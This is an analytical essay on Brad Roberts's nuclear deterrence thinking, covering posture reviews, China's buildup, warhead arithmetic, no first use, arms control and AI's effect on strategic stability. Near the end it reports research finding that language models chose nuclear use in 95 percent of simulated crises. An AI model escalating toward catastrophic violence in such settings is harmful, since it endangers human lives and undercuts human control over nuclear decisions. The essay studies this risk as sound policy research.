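Roberts thought the way the Pentagon reviewed its policies had helped to hide these failures. The Pentagon had done four Nuclear Posture Reviews since the Cold War, and in January 2020 he proposed not holding a fifth. Separate teams were reviewing nuclear weapons, missile defense, cyber and space, and nobody had to show that these capabilities together would defeat an enemy's strategy.

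Roberts wanted a single review that would begin with how to win, and so deter, a regional war against a nuclear-armed power, the subject of his theory of victory. It would then cover conflict short of war, the relationships the United States wants with its rivals, the threats it hopes to reduce, and only after these the choice of weapons. He considered merging just the nuclear, missile defense, cyber and space reviews, but expected that the armed services would then concentrate on conventional forces and leave everything else to specialists.

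The Biden administration began an "integrated strategic review" the following year. Roberts told the commission that it was a good idea but would probably fall short. The administration still produced a Nuclear Posture Review. An essay from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, also called for an end to the reviews, but its argument was that policy should come down from the White House rather than up from the departments.

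Combining the reviews in a single document would solve only part of the problem Roberts describes. He also blames turnover among leaders, habits formed during decades of military dominance, and the loss of offices that once did strategic thinking, all of which could persist after the reviews were combined.

### A second nuclear peer

In June 2021 Roberts told the commission that Russia, not China, set the requirements for US nuclear forces. Russia had more weapons of more kinds, could build them faster, and had gone much further in combining them with its conventional forces. The United States had long aimed for an arsenal "second to none", meaning it would neither accept inferiority nor seek superiority. Roberts said officials would have to work out whether this policy still made sense with two growing rivals. He advised Congress to keep funding the existing modernization program and to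 oppose minimum deterrence, but he did not ask for more deployed warheads.

Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, asked for a fuller study. The Washington Times (2023) describes the resulting 71-page report from the Livermore center. Roberts's study group had 18 members, including a former head of Strategic Command and Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Should Consider Expanding Nuclear Arsenal to Cope with China and Russia* adds the Pentagon's projection to the group's figures.

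| Year | Chinese forces | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Missiles able to reach the United States | About 20 | Roberts, 2023 interview |
| 2024 to 2026 | Land-based missiles able to reach the United States | About 360 | Roberts, 2023 interview |
| 2023 | All warheads | About 400 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2035 | All warheads | About 1,500 | Pentagon, in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
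| 2036 | Long-range warheads | More than 1,338 | Study group, in The Washington Times |
| 2036 | Shorter-range nuclear missiles | 450, up from 224 in 2023 | Study group, in The Washington Times |

The newspaper's breakdown of the 1,338 warheads adds up to about 1,410, with 1,140 on land-based missiles, 252 on submarines and at least 18 for bombers. All the figures for the 2030s are forecasts, and the Chinese government explains little. Roberts stresses that nobody outside China knows where the buildup will stop, and says that in 20 years of unofficial talks he never heard a Chinese military expert use the word "parity".

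The group called its subject the "one plus one equals three" problem because Russia is one danger, China is another, and facing both at once is a third. Members considered having the United States build thousands of new weapons in anticipation of Chinese growth, but thought this would start an arms race. They also rejected accepting more risk and waiting, because the threats were already visible. They chose a middle course of limited increases and an arms control offer to both rivals.

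The report judged existing US forces "only marginally sufficient" for current needs. It recommended preparing to put stored warheads back on missiles once New START no longer applied. It also supported a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines and proposed that the government explore making some land-based missiles mobile so they would be harder to destroy.

These are the group's conclusions, and individual members may not have agreed with all of them, but Roberts defends the middle course and the two main additions as his own view. In a June 2023 talk, summarized in SMA's *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer* (2023), he put more emphasis on politics, urging the United States to build better relationships with the future leaders of Russia and China and to give its allies a larger part in deterrence.

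### How many warheads are enough?

A hypothetical example shows why deterring two rivals doesn't necessarily require twice as many warheads. The United States, Russia and China each have 1,500 long-range warheads. Russia and China attack together and destroy every American silo and bomber base, but 600 American warheads survive on submarines. If planners believe that 300 warheads would deter Moscow and 200 would deter Beijing, the surviving force can deter both with 100 to spare. Russia and China could add another thousand warheads without changing this, unless they could hit the submarines with them.

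Now the planners decide that they must also be able to destroy 360 Chinese silos, using two warheads on each. That adds 720 warheads to the 500 they already needed, leaving the surviving force 620 short. The added requirement depends on the number of silos rather than the number of Chinese warheads, so it is 720 whether each silo holds a missile with one warhead or with three.

Much of the disagreement about warhead numbers is therefore about targets. In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Weaver and Woolf 2024), Greg Weaver concludes that the United States may need more than the 1,550 deployed warheads New START allowed if it is to deter large and limited attacks by both rivals at once. Amy Woolf considers what stability talks and risk-reduction measures could achieve. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Kroenig and Rosenstein 2025) also calls for more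 deployed warheads and new regional weapons. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, holds that about 1,800 deliverable strategic warheads are already enough against both countries. The Federation of American Scientists usefully asks whether China's buildup would stop US forces from doing what deterrence requires of them. The 2023 group was certain that China's emergence as a second peer would renew the debate about whether the United States must be able to strike enemy nuclear forces at all.

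Lynn Rusten, who worked on arms control in Obama's White House, objected to the 2023 report on different grounds. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the American stockpile would never equal the Russian and Chinese ones combined, and that Russia would match any American increase while China would take it into account. She wanted Washington to keep mutual limits with Russia and perhaps restrain itself while it sought talks with China. The group never proposed to match the combined total, but her point about how Russia and China would react is harder to answer. Roberts said "Of course there's that risk" when an interviewer raised it.

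He considers the risk worth taking because doing nothing is dangerous too. But the middle course depends on the arms control offer to keep the increases from turning into a race. Roberts told the commission in 2021 that the United States might have little or no influence over China's next choices. If he is right, China could reject the offer, leaving the United States with only the increases.

Roberts and Rusten disagree in part about whether stronger forces calm rivals or provoke them. Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice*, published in September 2026, examines whether different US nuclear strategies have coincided with few or many nuclear crises. That is a good historical test of both views, but the number of crises must be interpreted carefully. Presidents may expand the arsenal because the world has become dangerous, so crises could coincide with a buildup that didn't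 cause them. Few crises could mean either that a strategy deterred every challenge or that nobody wanted to start a crisis.

### War in a second region

In January 2020 Roberts pointed out that the Pentagon no longer planned to fight two wars at once, although the United States still protected allies in several regions. If it sent ships, aircraft and munitions to defend Latvia, it could not also use them to defend Taiwan. Chinese leaders would face weaker conventional forces and might see an opportunity, so a war in one region could undermine deterrence in another.

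The 2023 group thought that Russia and China might exploit this deliberately. It noted their February 2022 promise of "no limits" cooperation and warned that by acting together they could divide American forces, slow reinforcements and use nuclear threats to keep the United States out. Lyons (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* after comparing a minimal force, the current modernization program and a larger force. He finds the first two inadequate for simultaneous crises.

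The danger is real, but it is mainly a shortage of conventional forces. Using nuclear weapons to make up for that shortage would mean threatening to start a nuclear war because conventional forces were committed elsewhere. An enemy might well not believe such a threat, and Roberts has praised earlier administrations for relying less on nuclear threats of that kind. More munitions and stronger allied forces would address the shortage more directly. Nuclear forces have the narrower role of deterring either rival from using its own nuclear weapons while the United States is occupied with the other.

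### No first use

Roberts opposes a U.S. no-first-use policy, which would be a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. He also opposes the related declaration that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. He worries that an aggressor with weapons of mass destruction might feel freer to attack a U.S. ally with conventional forces. Japan hopes that Washington will keep the option of first use, and its concern has grown as the conventional military balance in Asia has shifted toward China. Roberts also expects that China would welcome the promise without changing its own forces.

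Nina Tannenwald argues in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* that the dangers of threatening first use now outweigh the hoped-for benefits. Steve Fetter and Jon Wolfsthal contend in *No First Use and Credible Deterrence* that a no-first-use pledge would not weaken deterrence of nuclear attack, since the United States could still retaliate. They see little evidence that nuclear weapons are much use for anything else. Roberts acknowledges that the pledge would also help in a crisis, because a rival that doesn't fear an American first strike has less reason to use its weapons before losing them.

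Roberts points out that rivals may not believe such a promise, because the Soviet Union made one publicly while secretly planning to strike first. This weakens the arguments both for and against the promise, since one that Chinese leaders disbelieve would neither reassure them nor embolden them much. His better argument is that Japan and South Korea might take the promise seriously even if China didn't. It would then harm the alliances, and the critics would need to show that Washington could reassure its allies in some other way.

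### Mutual vulnerability with China

Chinese officials have long asked the United States to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Roberts told the commission that Washington doesn't dispute this vulnerability but has never acknowledged it as a matter of policy, partly because it feared that both Beijing and Tokyo would see doing so as appeasement. He thought that an acknowledgment might slow China's buildup, make no difference, or come too late to be believed. He left the choice to the Biden administration.

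That is an oddly cautious position for someone who had complained the year before that Washington kept leaving China's central question unanswered. The argument for answering it is that the United States would give up no weapon and no real protection, since it can't escape Chinese retaliation anyway. Roberts can point out that Chinese officials took the 2010 missile defense statement, which was also meant to reassure, as weakness. But one misread statement is weak evidence that the United States should never answer. An answer would have mattered more, though, when China had 20 missiles and real doubts about whether any would get through than it does now that China has hundreds and needs American reassurance less.

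### Arms control after New START

Roberts supports arms control if it deals with current dangers. In January 2020 he wrote that the United States should be able to accept a legally binding limit on homeland missile defense, which China and Russia want. In his view, the interceptors are meant to stop a country like North Korea from blackmailing Washington with one or a few missiles, and a limited number can do that. He also criticized President Trump's resistance to extending New START.

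The strongest objection to arms control is that Russia cheats. It violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and Roberts himself asked whether the United States should reward such conduct with new agreements. The problem with China is that it has refused to negotiate for decades. In 2019, the American and Chinese governments agreed to end the semi-official talks in which Roberts had taken part. He thinks American diplomats will have to persuade China that talks are in its interest, because repeated demands for openness have failed, and so has pressure.

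The Arms Control Association's *ACA Warns Against Calls for Buildup* (2023) described New START as the last remaining nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia and warned of an unconstrained competition among three powers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but pledged to stay under the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, which removed the legal obstacle to the study group's main recommendation. The United States could now return stored warheads to its missiles without any other country's consent, but the arms control half of the group's plan still needed agreement from Russia and China.

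Roberts helped prepare *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues 2026), which summarizes a December 2025 workshop at Livermore on the balance among the United States, Russia and China. A treaty among the three would have to settle whether China gets the same limit as the others, which would allow it to keep building, or a lower one, which it would have little reason to accept.

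## Emerging technology, AI and strategic stability

Every estimate of how many warheads are enough assumes that some will survive an attack. Submarines have to stay hidden, and a president needs time to find out what is happening before giving an order. Cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and AI might make it harder to hide submarines and to find out what is happening in time. By 2020, one British scholar's catalog listed nearly 300 publications on such technologies. Roberts (2021), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, tried to identify the lessons of this literature.

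### The review and its 14 effects

Roberts concentrated on cyber, space and AI among the newer military technologies, which are usually called "emerging and disruptive technologies." He also included multi-domain complexity, the interaction of land, sea, air, space, cyber and nuclear operations in one conflict, because military planners have to deal with all of them together.

Researchers at the center compiled a bibliography of English-language work available at the end of 2020, mostly from American and European universities and think tanks. Roberts then picked out the main claims about stability and sorted them by whether they concerned war, a crisis or peacetime. Where he could find little in print, he sometimes used arguments from the center's workshops. He ended up with 14 possible effects on stability.

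| Phase | Possible effect on | One claim | A competing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Starting a war | Leaders have more reason to act early and decisively | Change is gradual |
| War | Striking first | Better targeting makes it more attractive | Forces survive better, and nobody escapes retaliation |
| War | Controlling a war | Leaders have less time and may be overconfident | Well-integrated forces give more control |
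| War | Using nuclear weapons | Conventional attacks may hit nuclear systems | Leaders have more non-nuclear options |
| War | Restoring deterrence | States lose confidence that they can retaliate | Little changes between large nuclear powers |
| War | Ending a war | An attack may leave no government to negotiate with | The effect is unpredictable |
| Crisis | Reading the adversary | Covert action becomes easier | Movements become easier to see |
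| Crisis | Consulting and deliberating | Leaders have less time and rely more on machines | None listed |
| Crisis | Signaling | Confusion garbles messages | Governments gain more direct channels |
| Crisis | Combining operations | Advanced states do it better | Dominance becomes harder |
| Peacetime | Gaining an advantage | The first to adapt benefits | The advantage is short-lived |
| Peacetime | Accepting restraint | States fear secret competition | Shared vulnerability encourages it |
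| Peacetime | Verifying treaties | Cheating is easier to hide | Monitoring improves |
| Peacetime | Alliances | Weaker allies fear being left behind | Allies gain military strength |

These claims come from the authors and workshop participants Roberts surveyed. He doesn't count how many people hold each one or grade their evidence, so the list is a guide to the arguments and can't settle them. He also left Russian and Chinese writing for later, although whether a new American sensor frightens Beijing depends on what people there believe about it. The omission is serious by his own standards, since his work on theories of victory depends on reading Russian and Chinese strategists.

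### AI in an imagined crisis

Suppose Chinese warships surround Taiwan for an exercise, and on the second night forty mobile missile launchers leave their bases on the mainland. The launchers could be taking part in the exercise, hiding from an American strike or preparing to fire. An American AI system that combines satellite images with radio intercepts detects the movement within minutes.

Machine learning helps analysts combine information about an adversary from many sources. In a 2019 report on AI that Roberts quotes, his Livermore colleague Zachary Davis expected stability to benefit if this led to better-informed decisions. Davis also warned that several technologies together might produce surprises that leave everyone more confused. In this crisis, the president could learn where the launchers are and still not know why they moved. China could also try to fool the software. *Deterring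 or Spiralling?*, a Hague Centre for Strategic Studies report by Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), cites NATO research in which tanks could pass for cars and basic camouflage deceived advanced infrared sensors.

On time to deliberate, Roberts lists only destabilizing claims, namely that leaders will have less time and less clarity and will rely more on autonomous systems. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, makes a counterargument that Roberts omits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that software that recognizes a missile launch faster could give leaders more time to decide. If recognition takes two minutes instead of seven, the president has five more minutes to think.

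Those minutes help only if somebody is willing to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was malfunctioning. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and her co-authors that suggest an officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine too much. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid hadn't flagged, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Another problem is that developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated attacks, because there are few real ones.

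Even if the launch report is false, American commanders can see the launchers and could try to destroy them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Roberts quotes, argue that accurate weapons have largely defeated hardened shelters and that better sensors are now eroding concealment. These changes make striking first more attractive and give Chinese leaders a reason to fire before they lose the launchers.

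One argument for stability is that forces can also become harder to destroy, and that neither country can escape retaliation. Horowitz explains that finding launchers isn't enough, because the attacker also has to track them all at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers an hour can be 20 kilometers away when a missile with a 20-minute flight arrives. On open ground, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometers. AI could also make decoys more convincing. American commanders might therefore judge an attack hopeless while Chinese leaders feared that it would work, and that fear could be enough to start a war.

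### What Roberts finds wrong with the literature

Roberts complains that many authors assume new technologies are disruptive and therefore dangerous, without showing it. He writes that all new technologies disrupt something, usually for both good and ill, and that a skilled competitor may benefit. He also objects that most studies examine one technology at a time and seldom state how long it will take to mature. Readers who put the studies together can get the impression that all the technologies will arrive at once.

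His own list only partly solves these problems. It covers many technologies, but it can place claims about drones and quantum sensors under the same effect without showing which will matter sooner.

Roberts also observes that essentially every hypothesis has produced a counter-hypothesis, and he doubts that anyone can easily settle these disputes without more real data. In one of the few experiments he quotes, Horowitz and two co-authors found that people were more willing to shoot down another country's drone than a crewed aircraft, but less willing to escalate when they lost a drone of their own. Drones might therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous, and the experiment can't show which effect would matter more in a real crisis. Roberts's proposal to test rival claims in debates and wargames is sensible, but opposing claims aren't necessarily equally likely, and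 he seldom says which he finds stronger.

### Neither catastrophe nor reassurance

Roberts rejects the conclusion, drawn from combining the gloomiest claims, that complexity will overwhelm governments and end in catastrophe. That would require all the problems to arrive at nearly the same time, and they are maturing at different rates. He also rejects the more hopeful view that the great powers will see the risks and restrain themselves, because none of them can stop competing if stopping would leave it badly exposed.

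Different rates of development make a single overwhelming crisis less likely, but they also mean that one country may have an important weapon years before its rival can counter it. Roberts counts this uneven timing among the main sources of disruption, and his position is more convincing than the optimistic view.

He draws three conclusions of his own:

- In war, the technologies will probably favor the countries that have best prepared their ideas and organizations, as well as their forces, to fight in every domain.
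- In a crisis, they will worsen existing instabilities and add some new ones, but their effect on the nuclear threshold will probably be marginal. Nothing available "promises complete success" in removing an enemy's ability to retaliate.
- In peacetime, they will encourage hopes of getting ahead, but no amount of competition will end mutual vulnerability. Once governments lose hope of a lasting advantage, they may become willing to accept restraint.

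The first conclusion fits his complaint about American strategic atrophy, and Horowitz agrees that doctrine matters more than technological leadership alone. But the conclusion is hard to test in advance, because people usually judge who was best prepared after seeing who won.

The second argument is incomplete. Mutual vulnerability discourages a disarming strike, but the new technologies might still make limited nuclear use, the subject of Roberts's theories of victory, more likely. For example, if a conventional attack on a satellite also blinded a nuclear warning system, the victim could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Roberts lists this danger, which specialists call entanglement, but the survival of mutual vulnerability doesn't show that the danger is small.

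Technology could also make limited nuclear use less likely. In a 2020 progress report on the center, Roberts argued that combining cyber and space operations with other forces would give the United States more non-nuclear ways to influence an enemy's decisions about whether to escalate. The United States could then rely less on nuclear threats that an enemy might not believe.

### What Roberts has said about AI itself

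The review contains very little of Roberts's own view of AI. He names it as one of the three most prominent technologies, but most of the passages about it are quotations, and his conclusions treat the technologies as a group. The Wilson Center's *Dr. Brad Roberts* lists later works on China's arsenal, the morality of nuclear weapons and "counterforce" (attacking an enemy's nuclear forces). Readers have to infer much of his opinion of AI from what he wrote about emerging technology in general. His work on the center's 2026 wargame concerns AI only as a research tool.

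His colleagues have dealt with the subject more directly. Loss (2018) compiled *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* as reading for a meeting on whether AI would require a new approach to nuclear deterrence by the end of the following decade. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) summarized the discussion in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. Davis's report followed in 2019. Roberts wrote his 2021 review for a joint project with the European Leadership Network, and his colleagues contributed to a study with the same organization in 2022.

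The center returned to AI at a January 2024 workshop, which Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues (2024) summarized in *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI*. The panel on nuclear stability concluded that AI in nuclear command and communications posed little risk to stability, and stressed that no current system could launch weapons by itself. Panelists expected AI to help countries both find and hide nuclear forces, perhaps leading to a race between decoys and software that detects them. The panel's conclusion is close to Roberts's 2021 view, but he was not an author of the summary.

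### What has held since 2021

Roberts's central technical judgment, that no known technology seems likely to eliminate a major power's ability to retaliate, still looks right. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 mobile launchers and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 95 percent per launcher, that chance falls below 1 percent. The attacker would also have to find the submarines, and Horowitz expects real-time tracking to remain hard because underwater drones have limited power and communicating through seawater is difficult.

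He adds that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. There is some reason to worry about this with AI, because participants in the center's 2024 workshop already thought advances were coming years ahead of expectations. But faster progress in software doesn't by itself improve batteries or underwater communication.

Ellison and colleagues surveyed 25 security specialists, who scored five technologies from 1 to 5 for their effect on stability. For its role in a first strike, 24 percent gave AI a 4 or 5, compared with 68 percent for hypersonic missiles and 62 percent for space systems. But 66 percent gave AI a 4 or 5 for disrupting an enemy's ability to choose targets and analyze incoming attacks. The panel was small, and opinions about impact don't measure what a weapon can do. Still, the answers suggest that AI threatens the information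 leaders rely on more than their missiles.

Roberts's complaint about exaggerated writing has also held up. Ellison and colleagues describe the discussion of new technology and nuclear weapons as "both alarmist and unspecific". They report that senior American officials, asked in private sessions, could not name a specific Chinese military AI program behind their fears about stability. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search for writing on the subject since 2022 that found mostly negative views. The search used a chatbot and excluded writing by or about the US military, so it is only a rough indication.

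The war in Ukraine provides some of the data that Roberts lacked. In their *Introduction* to a set of articles on emerging technology and stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that cyberattacks, satellite intelligence and hypersonic missiles have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation there. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and NATO has not fought Russia directly.

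### What has aged

The 2021 review tests whether the most capable country could disarm its rival, while Horowitz is concerned with how the least secure countries might use AI. He argues that governments confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI, but those that fear losing their weapons may accept unreliable automation to respond faster. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do so, and cites Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Autocrats may have another motive, because machines would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey a launch order.

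Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test this, but the argument changes how to read Roberts's judgment, because a government can adopt risky AI if it believes its forces are vulnerable, even when they aren't. The argument also suggests that China's buildup, usually a cause for alarm, could make Beijing less tempted to automate its response.

Horowitz expects the worst risks early in a technology's life, when users trust it more than its performance deserves. Later they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Experience should eventually make their expectations more accurate. Trinkunas and Lin also stress the psychology of leaders in a crisis, and report that their contributors are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. Roberts gives such effects too little weight when he infers that emerging technologies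 will affect the nuclear threshold only marginally because retaliatory forces would survive.

Military use of AI has also expanded considerably. At the January 2024 workshop, participants expected errors and security problems to keep large language models out of American national security missions. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon has since used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. They write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" for now, although work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) predicts that AI will probably enter nuclear command systems over the next decade.

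Much of the dispute is now about advice to human decision-makers. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars might escalate. That will require care, because the results may depend heavily on how a simulation is designed. Researchers at King's College London found that language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The AI opponents in the Livermore center's wargame, however, rarely escalated.

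A more basic challenge to Roberts concerns AI far more capable than what militaries use today. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could weaken the near-certainty of retaliation on which deterrence depends. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, regards much of the talk about AI transforming deterrence as hype. Her leading example is the claim that a rival's progress toward superintelligence could open opportunities for a disarming strike. Roberts's 2021 argument can't rule out such a strike, because he assessed the technologies he could see at the time. But anyone who expects AI to overturn deterrence still has to explain how it would find a rival's submarines, and how an attacker could be sure enough of success to risk retaliation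 against its own cities.

### Restraint before a near miss

Roberts thought that agreements to reduce these risks in a crisis would probably require a catalyst, such as a narrow escape from disaster, and diplomats willing to champion them. The American and Chinese presidents reached one modest agreement without such a shock in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp consider this a valuable first step that still needs much work.

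The promise required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its weapons. They can also still use AI to detect an attack and advise the person who decides. China has been less willing to accept wider commitments. According to Ellison and colleagues, it declined to sign a plan for responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported in September 2024.

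Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy, so a rival would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Such an agreement seems more achievable than a ban, because inspectors can't tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. But explaining how a system works might help a rival improve its own. Horowitz also expects the countries least confident in their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to promise human control over nuclear launches.
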